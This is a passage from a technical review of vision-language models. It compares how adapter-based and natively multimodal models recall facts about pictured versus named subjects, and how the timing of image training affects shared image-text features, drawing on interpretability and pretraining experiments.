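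Comparing each model's answers when given a subject's name with its answers when given a picture would remove the difference between models. Cohen and colleagues did this for adapter-based models, using only subjects that each model could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly with the name and 27.6% with the picture, a relative loss of 39%. Forgetting cannot explain most of this loss, because the same model answered more questions correctly when given the name. Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, fell only from 47.6% to 43.3%.

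The zero loss in Gemma-3-12B is less certain. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues asked the same model questions about athletes, musicians and landmarks. It answered 80.7% correctly when given the subject's name and 66.5% when given a picture. They apparently did not discard pictures that the model failed to recognise, and the named and pictured subjects were different sets, so this gap may be compatible with the zero loss.

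Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, did check recognition. They tested Gemma-3-12B alongside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Each model got 13% to 21% of questions wrong with the picture alone but right once the question named the subject. This does not strictly contradict a zero loss, because they counted only questions that the model got right only when the subject was named, whereas a difference in accuracy also includes questions that the model answers better with a picture. Their recognition check was also easier. The model had to accept the right name and reject three wrong ones, which it might manage without being able to produce the name.

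### What the discarded pictures leave out

Discarding unrecognised pictures isolates the second step, but it hides any advantage that one kind of model has in the first, recognition. Pixtral-12B misidentified about 24% of the pictures. Venhoff and colleagues examined 100 of these errors and saw no bias towards particular topics. Many of the answers were too general, such as a county instead of a town, and some named a similar subject, such as the wrong ocean liner.

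In more recent models, recognition appears to be the larger problem. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, all of which reason in text before they answer. On average, 76.3% of the models' errors came from misidentifying the subject, and naming the subject fixed 84.9% of those errors. Once such a model has written the correct name in its reasoning, it can look up the fact as it would for any text. It still has to find the name, a difficulty that Venhoff and colleagues designed their benchmark to exclude.

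### Which layers supply the fact

Accuracy alone does not show how a model gets its answers, so Venhoff and colleagues compared the internals of five models: three LLaVA models with large losses in accuracy, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of these, only Gemma-3-12B is natively multimodal.

They began with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. They added noise to the tokens that identify the subject, either its name or the image tokens, until the model's prediction changed substantially. They then estimated how much each attention or feed-forward component would help to restore the original prediction:

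*a* = |Σ_d *G_d* (*H_d*^clean − *H_d*^noisy)|

*H* is the component's output at one token, with and without noise, and *d* runs over its dimensions. *G* is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that output affects the gap between the clean and noisy predictions. A component scores highly if the noise changed its output and the prediction is sensitive to the change.

When given a name, every language model relied on the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle and late layers at the last token. When given a picture, the LLaVA models relied only on the middle and late layers at the last token, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used the early layers at the image tokens. SpiritLM, a text model later adapted to speech, has a problem similar to LLaVA's. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) found that written input activates its recall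 mechanisms much more readily than spoken input does.

The team trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer to identify the object in a photograph from 50 categories, which would show when recognition happens. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. This fits the agreement between words and images that Wybitul and colleagues found in the first layer of a smaller Gemma 3.

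But the probes read the activations at the question's tokens, whereas the early networks would have to add the fact at the image tokens. The probes therefore show when information about the object reaches the text, which may be after it first appears in the image tokens. Recognising one of 50 kinds of object is also easier than recognising a particular glacier or person.

### Supplying the missing facts

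If LLaVA fails because its image tokens miss the early feed-forward networks, giving it the output of those networks should help. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that it got wrong and its original language model got right. They ran the language model on the subject's name, saved the outputs of its early feed-forward networks, and copied them into LLaVA while it processed the picture.

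A picture has no tokens corresponding to the words of a name, so they used gradients to choose the position where the copied outputs would move LLaVA furthest towards the original's answer. On average, this corrected 35% of the errors. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching LLaVA's own image activations corrected 13%.

The 35% shows that even after visual training, LLaVA's later layers can still use facts in the form the original model supplies. It is weaker evidence that late recognition is why those facts were missing, because the copied outputs come from a model that was given the name in text and may contain both the subject's identity and the answer. The method also had an advantage over random placement because it used the original model's answer to choose the position.

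Back-patching tests more directly whether late recognition is the problem, since it adds no information from another model. It did no better than random placement of the copied facts, but the choice of layers may have limited its effect. In the two smaller LLaVA models, the team copied from layers 6–16, where recognition may not have been complete, into layers 1–11. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they copied from layers 27–37 into layers 13–23, so the early layers received no copies.

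Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best layers for back-patching, but it still helped little with factual questions. It raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in Qwen2-VL-7B, 1.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 2.4 in Pixtral-12B, although Pixtral's accuracy was 38 points lower with pictures than with names. Across all five tasks, which included counting and arithmetic, back-patching closed about a third of the gap between text and images. Late alignment with text may therefore matter more for tasks such as counting and arithmetic than for recalling facts.

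Having the model write the subject's name also sends the subject through the early layers. Venhoff and colleagues asked each model to describe the picture, identify the subject and then answer. Accuracy with pictures rose from 36% to 48% in Pixtral-12B and from 56% to 71% in Pixtral-Large, nearly matching their language models under similar instructions. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 8. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 did slightly worse than without the instructions, partly because its answers became less orderly.

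Late recognition cannot fully explain why step-by-step reasoning helps. Gemma-3-12B had no gap to close, yet its accuracy rose by 6 points with pictures and by 1 point with names. Reasoning step by step may also make a model examine a picture more carefully.

### The same layers, but perhaps not the same neurons

A circuit is the set of components in a model that carries out a task. If a picture and a name pass through the same circuit, that is stronger evidence that images and text share features than similar activations are, because the model might not use those activations.

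The strength of this evidence depends on how finely researchers divide the model. Venhoff and colleagues scored each layer's attention and feed-forward components as whole units. A feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons, so a picture and a name could depend on the same network without using any of the same neurons.

For each task, Nikankin and colleagues ranked individual neurons and attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) by their estimated effect on the answer, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then compared the sets for text and images, correcting for the overlap expected by chance. In the table, "subject" means the tokens of the picture or of the text that replaces it.

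| Position | Average overlap of text and image circuits | Effect of exchanging the two circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Close to 0 | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little effect |
| Last token | 38% | Little effect |

The near-zero overlap at the subject's tokens held in every model and task, including factual recall in Gemma-3-12B. Some mismatch is unavoidable because a picture requires visual processing that a name does not. But if recall used the same neurons for pictures and names, at least some of them should appear in both circuits. At the question and the last token, the image and text circuits used different components that did much the same job, so the two modalities seem to converge there.

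*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication that the search found. The researchers gave models false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked a question about the subject, either naming it or showing it in a picture. They kept only subjects that the model could recognise and facts that it knew from both the name and the picture. For Gemma-3-12B, this left 1,528 of 37,970 pairs of subjects and false statements.

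The models tended to answer from the false statement when the question named the subject, but from memory when it showed a picture of the subject. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory in 2% of cases with the name and 83% with the picture. When asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from memory in 4% of cases with the name and 52% with the picture.

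Turning off early feed-forward networks at the image tokens made both models rely more on the false statement. This supports Venhoff and colleagues' finding that these two models recall facts about pictured subjects in their early layers. When the subject was named, attention to the false statement suppressed the recall. Blocking the name's tokens from attending to the statement moved the models back towards the remembered answer. The same block at image tokens had little effect.

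Paraselli and colleagues conclude that the models identify pictured subjects too late to connect them with the name in the false statement. When the researchers back-patched image activations from later layers into the first layer, the models accepted the false statement almost as often as when the subject was named instead of pictured.

One explanation that fits these results is that the early networks recognise a building in a specifically visual form. The model could then retrieve the building's country through neurons that respond to pictures before it can match the building with its written name. The models accepted the false statement more often when it used the same picture instead of the name. A different photograph of the same subject had a weaker effect, although a general representation of the building should have matched both photographs. Nobody has yet tested this explanation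 in Gemma-3-12B by removing a building's text direction from the early image tokens.

Unlike Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B accepted the false statement almost as often with pictures as with names, and suppressed early recall in both cases. Both models are natively multimodal, so native multimodality alone is not enough to make a model treat pictures and names alike. Size alone is not enough either, because larger Qwen2.5-VL and Ministral models still treated the two differently. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce the difference between pictures and names. It stayed about the same in Ministral-3-8B and grew slightly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It shrank in Gemma-3-12B, but mainly because the model began to answer from memory more often when given a name.

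### Where the model learned the fact

A model that answers questions about pictures accurately may not have learned the facts from text. LLaVA's knowledge of the Perito Moreno Glacier probably comes from its language model, which was trained only on text. A natively multimodal model may also have seen photographs of the glacier with captions that mention Argentina. It could then answer from the picture without using anything it learned from text alone, so a relative loss of zero would not be evidence of transfer.

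Researchers can control how a model learns a fact by teaching it something new in one modality and testing it in the other. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) did this in both directions and found that knowledge transferred only partly. Larger models learned more within each modality, but the proportion that transferred hardly changed. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), training on text-only questions about everyday culture consistently improved answers to picture versions of the questions. Training on the picture versions improved text answers less, by 1 to 9 percentage points. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), three models were taught new facts only through image-generation training. They could then use some of these facts in text answers, but they could often draw a fact correctly without being able to state it.

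Some knowledge from text does reach images in adapter-based models. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) trained the connection between an image encoder and a language model without any examples of broader categories, such as "bird" for a picture of a robin. The combined model could still name the categories, so it must have drawn on what the language model had learned from text. Knowledge of common categories may transfer more easily than facts about a particular glacier or person.

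The search found no study in which matched natively multimodal and adapter-based models learn the same new facts from text alone and are then tested on those facts with pictures.

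## Which difference between the models explains the difference in sharing?

Two comparisons of natively multimodal and adapter-based models seem to conflict. Serra and colleagues found that Chameleon and Emu3 keep images and text further apart than models built on a language model do. Venhoff and colleagues found that natively multimodal models lose less accuracy than adapter-based ones when a picture replaces a name in a factual question. But none of the five models that Venhoff and colleagues call native appears in the other study. Three of them, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Gemma 3, would not count as native by Serra and colleagues' definition, because they produce only text.

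Pixtral-12B, the only model both teams tested, shows that their results need not conflict. Its image and text activations mix in the late layers, which may be too late to help factual recall, and it lost 12% of its accuracy on facts when given pictures. The shared-axis model also showed that image and text can share features even when there is a gap between their activations.

### The recipes

Since "native" means different things in the two studies, the models' recipes are a better basis for comparison. The table draws mainly on the developers' own reports. The details for Chameleon come from Serra and colleagues, and those for Llama 4 come from An and colleagues and from the label Venhoff and colleagues give it. For LLaVA-OneVision, the table also draws on *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026). SigLIP is a vision encoder that, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions.

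| Model | Starting language model | When images entered training | Image input | Generates images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | None | From the start | Codes for local appearance | Yes | Separate in all layers |
| Emu3 | None | From the start | Codes for local appearance | Yes | Separate in all layers |
| Janus | DeepSeek-LLM 1.3B | After text | SigLIP | Yes, with separate codes | Mix in late layers |
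| VILA-U | LLaMA-2-7B | After text | Codes that carry meaning | Yes | Mix in late layers |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | After text | SigLIP | No | Mix in late layers |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | After text | New encoder, training objective undisclosed | No | Mix in late layers; recall loss 12.2% |
| Gemma 3 | None named | During pre-training, exact point undisclosed | SigLIP, frozen | No | Recall loss 0 (12B and 27B) |
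| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5 | After text | New encoder, first trained in CLIP's style | No | Recall loss 6.7% (7B), gain 8.2% (72B) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None listed | From the start, by Venhoff and colleagues' label | Encoder | No | Recall loss 5.3% |

Gemma 3 is probably natively multimodal in the sense used here, but the published information isn't enough to confirm it. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google trained the 12-billion-parameter version on 12 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. It does not state whether images were present from the first step, or how many of the tokens came from them. Gemma 3 also doesn't fully fit Venhoff and colleagues' definition of native models as trained end to end on multimodal data from the beginning, because Google kept its encoder frozen and computed the encoder's outputs in advance.

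### Does generating images push them away from text?

Serra and colleagues suggest three causes for the separation in Chameleon and Emu3: generating images as well as text, training from scratch on both, and using image tokens that record only local appearance. They introduce these as hypotheses but later call the narrow gate a "structural consequence" of combining all three. Their experiments don't support so firm a conclusion, because every model that mixes images with text differs from Chameleon and Emu3 in at least two of these ways. They also showed that a short round of training can remove the dependence on the end-of-image token, so the combination doesn't make that dependence unavoidable.

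The first cause has a plausible mechanism. At each position, the last layer has to produce a vector that predicts the next token. In Chameleon and Emu3, the token after a piece of an image is usually another image code, so training would push the late layers to move image activations towards the output vectors for image codes and away from those for words. LLaVA's training doesn't have this effect, because its loss ignores image positions. This account fits Emu3 well, since its image and text activations become less similar with depth. It explains less about Chameleon, where the cosine similarity between the two is already near 0 in the first layers, furthest from the output. Unrelated vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so image and text activations may never have become similar in Chameleon's early layers.

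Janus and VILA-U both generate images, yet both mix images with text in their late layers, so image generation alone is not enough to separate images from text. How strongly each model is evidence against this explanation depends on how it generates images.

Janus (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the weaker counterexample. It has two routes for images. It uses SigLIP and a small connector for images it has to interpret, and discrete codes from a different tokeniser, with their own connector and output layer, for images it has to generate. Half of the data in the two main training stages was for image generation. But when the model was learning to interpret images, the loss covered only the text, so Janus never had to predict the SigLIP tokens.

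Serra and colleagues tested how Janus interprets pictures. Their appendix lists its encoder as a discrete tokeniser, but their main text names SigLIP. Their results fit SigLIP better, because Janus's image tokens held a good deal of information about the animal from the earliest layers. So a model can still mix the pictures it reads with text when half its training is on generating pictures. The codes Janus uses to generate pictures may lie far from text, but nobody seems to have measured them.

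VILA-U avoids this problem because it uses the same codes to read and generate images. In *VILA-U*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned each 256-by-256-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid with four codes at each position, and trained LLaMA-2-7B to predict them. Most of the training examples they list were for generating images from text. If predicting image codes always made a model represent images and text more separately, the effect should appear in VILA-U.

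Even so, VILA-U's training applied less of this pressure than Chameleon's. When a picture was paired with a caption, the loss covered only whichever came second, so VILA-U learned to predict image codes when the picture followed the caption but not when it came first. VILA-U's main transformer also produces only one vector for each position, and a second network predicts the four codes from that vector, so training puts less pressure on the main transformer's late layers to resemble the codes. Comparing VILA-U's activations for pictures placed before and after their captions would show whether the order matters.

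These results leave open whether image generation contributes to separation in combination with another factor, because both models that separate images and text also generate images. One could test whether separation occurs without generation by examining a model that learns from raw image patches from the start but outputs only text, such as the encoder-free models of Shukor and colleagues.

### Training from scratch and low-level tokens

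The two remaining causes are harder to tell apart because they always occur together in the study. Only Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch, and only their image tokens record local appearance. The other four models started from a language model and receive image tokens that already carry meaning, so either difference would explain the result equally well.

The models' starting point and their first stage of training could both explain the difference in sharing. Starting from a language model gives images an existing set of text features to fit into. Janus's and LLaVA's connectors were first trained with the language model frozen, which pushed their image vectors towards those features. Chameleon and Emu3 had no such stage.

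The argument about image tokens concerns how much the transformer itself must learn about connecting pictures with words. *Emu3* (2024) describes a tokeniser trained to rebuild pictures so that they match the originals in both their pixels and the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. Neither comparison involves captions. VILA-U's tokeniser also learned to rebuild pictures, but a second objective trained it to represent each picture similarly to its caption. A tokeniser trained on both objectives from scratch matched only 5% of ImageNet photographs with the right category name. Starting from an encoder already trained on captions raised this to 73.3%. VILA-U's codes therefore contain much of what its transformer needs to connect a picture with words. They are also discrete, like Chameleon's, so discrete codes alone cannot explain the separation.

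Comparing VILA-U with Chameleon doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens, because the models differ both in their tokens and in that VILA-U started from LLaMA-2. Model size is an unlikely explanation for the difference in sharing, since VILA-U has the same number of layers and the same residual stream width as Chameleon-7B and Emu3.

According to *Pixtral 12B* (2024), Mistral trained Pixtral's vision encoder from scratch instead of using one from CLIP or SigLIP. If the encoder learned without captions, Pixtral shows that images can mix with text even when the encoder has not already aligned the two. Mistral does not report the encoder's training objective, so we can't tell whether it learned without captions. Whatever the objective was, the encoder's output carries more than local appearance. In a small comparison, Mistral connected the encoder to its language model, and it did about as well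 as a CLIP-type encoder on ordinary photographs and much better on charts and documents.

At most, then, Pixtral suggests that a ready-made encoder trained on captions is unnecessary. Meaningful image tokens may still be necessary. Pixtral is also built on Mistral Nemo 12B, so it provides no evidence about what happens without a pretrained language model. It belongs with LLaVA-OneVision in the table below.

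| | Image tokens carry meaning | Image tokens carry local appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Started from a language model | LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus, VILA-U: mix in late layers | Apertus 1.5: no measurement found |
| Trained on both from the start | Gemma 3 (probably): no measurement found | Chameleon, Emu3: separate in all layers |

Serra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no native model with a higher-level, continuous image input, which is where Gemma 3 would probably fit. Apertus 1.5 would fill the opposite gap, provided that its codes are as low-level as those of Chameleon, whose approach it follows. Repeating the cosine and clustering tests on these two models would be cheap, and every outcome would be informative:

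- If starting from a language model is what brings images and text together, Apertus 1.5 should mix them and Gemma 3 should not.
- If the content of the image tokens is what matters, Gemma 3 should mix them and Apertus 1.5 should not.
- If both models mix them, separation requires low-level tokens and training from scratch together.
- If neither does, either one is enough.

The test would not be perfect, because Gemma 3 doesn't generate images, and that could also explain why it mixed images with text. The existing evidence on Gemma 3 can't replace this test, because Wybitul and colleagues found early agreement between words and images only after subtracting the constant parts of the activations, so their result doesn't show how wide the gap is.

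Models without a vision encoder offer another way to study the effect of the tokens. Google's Gemma 4 family includes a 12-billion-parameter model that receives raw image patches and a 26-billion-parameter model with an encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares how much information such models gain from an image. The model without an encoder scored between 0.53 and 0.76, depending on the version and settings, and models with encoders scored between 0.65 and 0.82. The scores are close enough that one kind of model failing to learn from images would not be enough to explain a difference in features. However, the two Gemma models differ in more than the encoder. The larger one is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks.

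The same paper covers NEO and Mono-InternVL, two encoder-free designs whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Measuring the gap in each copy would show whether it narrows or widens as a model learns more from images.

Chameleon and Emu3 are the only two separated designs, so any other property they share could also be responsible. One such property is their large number of image tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Chameleon and 4,096 in Emu3, while VILA-U's smaller pictures take up 256 positions. A caption adds far fewer tokens, so most of the predictions for a captioned picture are of image codes. Emu3's developers halved the weight of those predictions to stop them from dominating the training. Training so heavily on visual detail may lead a transformer to use more of its residual stream for features that text never needs.

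### What separates good recall from poor recall

None of this explains the results on factual recall, because the models in that comparison differ in other ways. Gemma 3, Llama 4, Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and the LLaVA models all have a vision encoder, and none of them generates images. Low-level tokens and image generation therefore can't explain why the LLaVA models lost more than a third of their accuracy while Gemma 3 lost none. A frozen encoder can't explain this either, because both LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 have one.

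The most obvious remaining difference is when images entered training, and Qwen2.5-VL is the main evidence against that explanation. It started from a finished language model, but its smaller version lost little accuracy and its larger one lost none. Whether it is an exception depends on how it is classified. An and colleagues classify it as native, and under their definition it would be one more native model with good recall, although the way it was trained would be the same.

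Venhoff and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-VL's good recall to training on more than 4 trillion multimodal tokens. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the first of three training stages used 1.5 trillion tokens and changed only the vision encoder. The language model's weights changed only in the other two stages, which used 2 trillion and 0.6 trillion tokens. So 2.6 trillion tokens is a better measure of how much the language model itself could adapt to images.

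The amount of multimodal training is a reasonable explanation, but Google doesn't give the number of image tokens in Gemma 3's training, and Mistral gives no training total for Pixtral. Without those numbers, nobody can check whether the loss in recall shrinks steadily as multimodal training grows.

Timing aside, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 both use encoders that received extra training for work with a language model. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was first trained with a CLIP-style objective and then trained further together with the connector and the language model. Google tuned Gemma 3's encoder on data from visual assistant tasks before freezing it. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's encoder without further training. A better-adapted encoder might let the language model recognise a subject in its early layers, where it can still look up facts. Pixtral counts somewhat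 against this idea, because Mistral designed its encoder specifically for multimodal models, and the two Pixtral models still lost 12% and 18%.

### Why closed models cannot settle it

Some of the best-known examples of shared features come from models whose developers keep the training details private. One is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature can't be counted as evidence about either natively multimodal or adapter-based models, because Anthropic has not published whether Claude 3 Sonnet started from a language model, when images entered its training, or what form they take when they reach the main transformer.

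Finding shared features in a model isn't enough to determine whether it is natively multimodal or adapter-based. In a LLaVA model, which is adapter-based, text features for dolphins and marine research respond to pictures of dolphins. Words and images also share directions in Gemma 3, which is probably natively multimodal. A shared feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore compatible with either kind of training. Counting how many of its features are shared would not identify the training method either, because no one has established what count to expect from each kind of model.

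The recall comparison has the same problem with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Venhoff and colleagues classify both as native, and both lost only about 5% of their accuracy with pictures. OpenAI and Google have not released enough detail to show whether those losses come from early exposure to images, a very large amount of multimodal training or a strong vision encoder. Without these two models, the native group consists of Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Gemma 3.

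## Does it matter when images enter training, if all else is held fixed?

Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show how early exposure to images affects features. A cleaner method is to train several copies of one model and change only the point at which images enter. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026. In most of their experiments, models that received images late did worse on questions about images. None of the teams measured whether images and text shared more or fewer features, so their results are only indirect evidence about sharing.

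### Four hypotheses

According to the anchor hypothesis, a language model that is trained on images late reuses the features it already has, because mapping dog photos to an existing dog direction may reduce the error faster than building a new one. The joint-formation hypothesis is that a feature serves both modalities best if it is learned from both from the start. A dog feature learned from text may be a poor fit for how dogs look, so a model trained on images late would need to learn separate features for them.

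Joint training could also lead images and text to share fewer features. Both use the same weights, so an update that helps the model predict fur texture may make it worse at predicting grammar. According to the competition hypothesis, a model limits this damage by representing the two modalities in separate directions.

Finally, the order may not matter in the long run, because photographs and sentences describe the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if they learned from different kinds of data. Representations are alike in this sense when they place the same examples close together, as in neighbourhood overlap, so the hypothesis could be true of a model that has no shared features.

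| Hypothesis | Effect of a later start on sharing | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | More sharing | Shared directions match those of the original language model |
| Joint formation | Less sharing | Shared directions differ from those of a text-only model |
| Competition | More sharing | Images and text each do worse together than alone |
| Convergence | None, after enough training | Differences between early and late starts shrink over time |

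### Delaying images by up to 800 billion tokens

The largest set of timing experiments is in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, which a team at Meta and the University of Oxford published in August 2026. Their standard model has 16 layers, in which image and text tokens share attention but have separate feed-forward networks. A frozen SigLIP-2 encoder processes the pictures first, so the image tokens carry meaning from the start of training. The model learns to write captions and to generate pictures by removing noise from image vectors.

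Each model in the first experiment trained on 1 trillion tokens, of which the first 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion were text alone. The rest were half text and half image data, with the image data split evenly between captioning and generation. The team then tuned every model on questions about images and tested it. The later images entered training, the worse the models did on general questions, on charts and documents, on tasks such as counting and judging depth, and on image generation. Language scores rose as the text-only phase grew longer, but hardly changed between 600 and 800 billion tokens.

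In this design, adding images later also means training on fewer image tokens. The model trained on images from the start saw 500 billion image tokens, while the one that started on images latest saw 100 billion. The latter might have done worse simply because it was trained on less image data.

Another experiment in the same paper makes it possible to check this. The team trained models for 1 trillion tokens with images present from the start, in varying proportions, to find the best mixture of data. Five of these models were trained on the same total amounts of text and image data as the five models in the timing experiment. The last column gives their average score on questions about images.

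| Text-only phase in the timing experiment | Total text | Total image data | Score with the same totals, mixed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 billion | 500 billion | 37.0 |
| 200 billion | 600 billion | 400 billion | 36.6 |
| 400 billion | 700 billion | 300 billion | 38.1 |
| 600 billion | 800 billion | 200 billion | 37.0 |
| 800 billion | 900 billion | 100 billion | 35.8 |

Only the model with the least image data scored noticeably lower here, and even that drop could be partly chance, because similar mixtures elsewhere in the experiment differed by more than a point. If the amount of image data were the main cause of the decline, these scores should have fallen steadily too, so timing itself probably explains much of it.

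The team also ran a larger test that aimed to hold the amount of image data equal. They trained two mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. One received images throughout. The other received only text for the first 60% of training, then images at a higher density. The model that received images late scored 40.7 on questions about images, compared with 41.4 for the other, and 51.8 on language tasks, compared with 52.9. It did slightly better on charts and documents (26.2 against 25.2).

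The totals in this test may not have matched exactly. Half of 2 trillion tokens is 1 trillion, but only 0.8 trillion remain after 60% of training, so either the late model received somewhat less image data or its last phase was longer than the description implies. Even if the totals did match, a difference of less than a point between two single runs is weak evidence that timing matters at this scale.

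### A sharper drop when everything starts from random weights

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found a much larger effect. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer and a vision encoder, both from random weights. Image–text examples made up 10% of the training data. They introduced these examples at the first update or after 25%, 50% or 75% of training, and kept the number of image–text examples and the total compute the same. A later start therefore packed the same examples into fewer updates, and with a 75% start they made up about 40% of the data in the final quarter.

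| Images start | All questions about images | General | Charts and documents | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first update | 42.5 | 55.1 | 32.5 | 50.8 |
| After 25% | 35.0 | 43.8 | 19.4 | 52.0 |
| After 50% | 35.1 | 43.8 | 17.0 | 51.0 |
| After 75% | 34.4 | 42.8 | 17.2 | 50.8 |

A model can score well above zero on these questions by guessing from their wording. A text-only model given blank images scored 28.0. Relative to that baseline, introducing images late in training cut the model's gain from seeing them by about half.

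Nearly all of the drop appears when images are introduced 25% of the way through training. Waiting until 75% triples the length of the text-only phase and leaves a third as many updates for learning from images, yet the score hardly changes further. So neither the language model becoming gradually harder to change nor a shortage of updates explains the results well. The earliest part of training may matter most, or connecting a new, randomly initialized encoder to a partly trained model may cause problems whenever it happens.

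The frozen SigLIP-2 encoder might explain why the Meta and Oxford team found a smaller difference in their larger test. The encoder had already learned from captions, so their late model did not have to learn visual features from nothing. However, another experiment by Brown and colleagues counts against this explanation. They added images to a language model already trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, once with an encoder pretrained on captions and once with an encoder trained from scratch. The encoder trained from scratch did better, mainly on charts, documents and tasks that depend on visual detail. The two studies also differ in model size, architecture and data, so it remains unclear why their results differ.

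### An experiment in which later looked better

Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, seem to have found the opposite. They took a 1.4-billion-parameter language model at six points in its training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text, from the random starting weights to the finished model. From each point, they trained it on another 28 billion tokens, of which 10% were image captions, and then tuned it on questions about pictures. Performance on both images and text rose as the text phase lengthened to 80% of the full run, then fell at 100%. Adding images at 80% rather than 100% improved performance on six tasks by an average of 2%.

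The early part of this curve is weak evidence about order, because the models received very different amounts of training. The model that began with images was trained on 28 billion tokens in all, while the one that started on images at 80% had already been trained on 3.44 trillion tokens of text. After only 28 billion tokens, a model would know so little language that it would struggle to answer questions about pictures, whatever features it had formed.

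The drop from 80% to 100% has a different confound. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls almost to zero by the end of a training run. Keh and colleagues therefore had to raise it again so that the finished model could learn from images, whereas the model at 80% could continue on its original schedule. They think this restart may have caused the drop. Developers of adapter-based models usually restart a finished language model in the same way, so some of the disadvantage of adding images late may come from the restart rather than from training on text first.

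### Separate stages against mixed training

The Meta and Oxford team also tested whether a model can learn its tasks one after another. They divided 1 trillion tokens into half text, a quarter captioning and a quarter image generation, and trained on each kind in a separate stage, in all six possible orders. Two of these orders put both visual stages before text. A comparison model trained on all three kinds together, and every run used the same total amount of each.

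On visual tasks, mixed training scored higher than every sequential order, including the two that put vision first. Joint formation could explain this, but so could forgetting, since a network that trains on text alone for 500 billion tokens can overwrite what it learned about images. The team partly addressed forgetting by repeating each sequence with 12.5% of the data drawn from earlier stages. Scores rose slightly but stayed well below those of mixed training, though that share may have been too small to prevent forgetting. Even if it was large enough, better scores from mixed training would not show whether the tasks came to use common features.

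### Four signs of "vision laziness"

The Meta and Oxford team ran a separate set of experiments, with equal amounts of mixed training, to find out what a late start changes inside a model. They took language models trained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half image data. The image data consisted of captioning examples in one series and image generation examples in the other.

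In each layer, the feed-forward network for image tokens (the image network) started from random weights in all five models, so none had a head start in that part. The team found four changes as the text-only phase grew longer:

- The image network's activations became smaller during the mixed training, on average over 100,000 updates.
- The embeddings of the two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of an image became shorter. These tokens pass through the feed-forward network for text.
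- The image network's output also became smaller when the trained model was captioning or generating a picture. The team measured this as ‖*y*‖/√*n*, the typical size of one number in an output *y* of *n* numbers.
- Image patches received a smaller share of attention, from text tokens during captioning and from other patches during generation. The fall was largest in the middle and late layers.

The team calls this pattern "vision laziness". They think a model already good at language relies on its predictions from text and leaves its visual part underdeveloped. They suggest this may explain the falling scores in the 1-trillion-token experiment, although those scores come from different training runs.

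All four measurements are of activity or attention, so they don't show whether images and text share features. The anchor hypothesis even predicts a smaller contribution from the image network. If the encoder's vector for a dog photo, after passing through the shared attention, already points along the direction that text uses for dogs, the image network has little to add. If the model instead represents pictured dogs along a separate direction, the image network may have to build that direction, and its output will be larger. A small contribution from the image network could therefore mean either that the model has learned little about pictures or that it reuses more of its language features.

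The size of an output is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the vector it changes. An update of length 1 matters much more to a residual stream of length 2 than to one of length 100. Language models trained for different amounts of time may have residual streams of different sizes, in which case equally important updates would differ in length.

The shorter embeddings could also be due to the team's use of weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update. If the two image markers already had embeddings during the text-only phase, those embeddings would have gone unused and could only have shrunk. A longer text-only phase would then leave them shorter, regardless of how well the model later learned to use images.

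The fall in attention is the most direct sign that a model uses an image less, but it could have another explanation. A model that learned to collect an image's content in one token, as Chameleon does, would attend less to the patches while still using the image. Blocking the text's access to the patches and to the markers in turn would show which explanation is correct.

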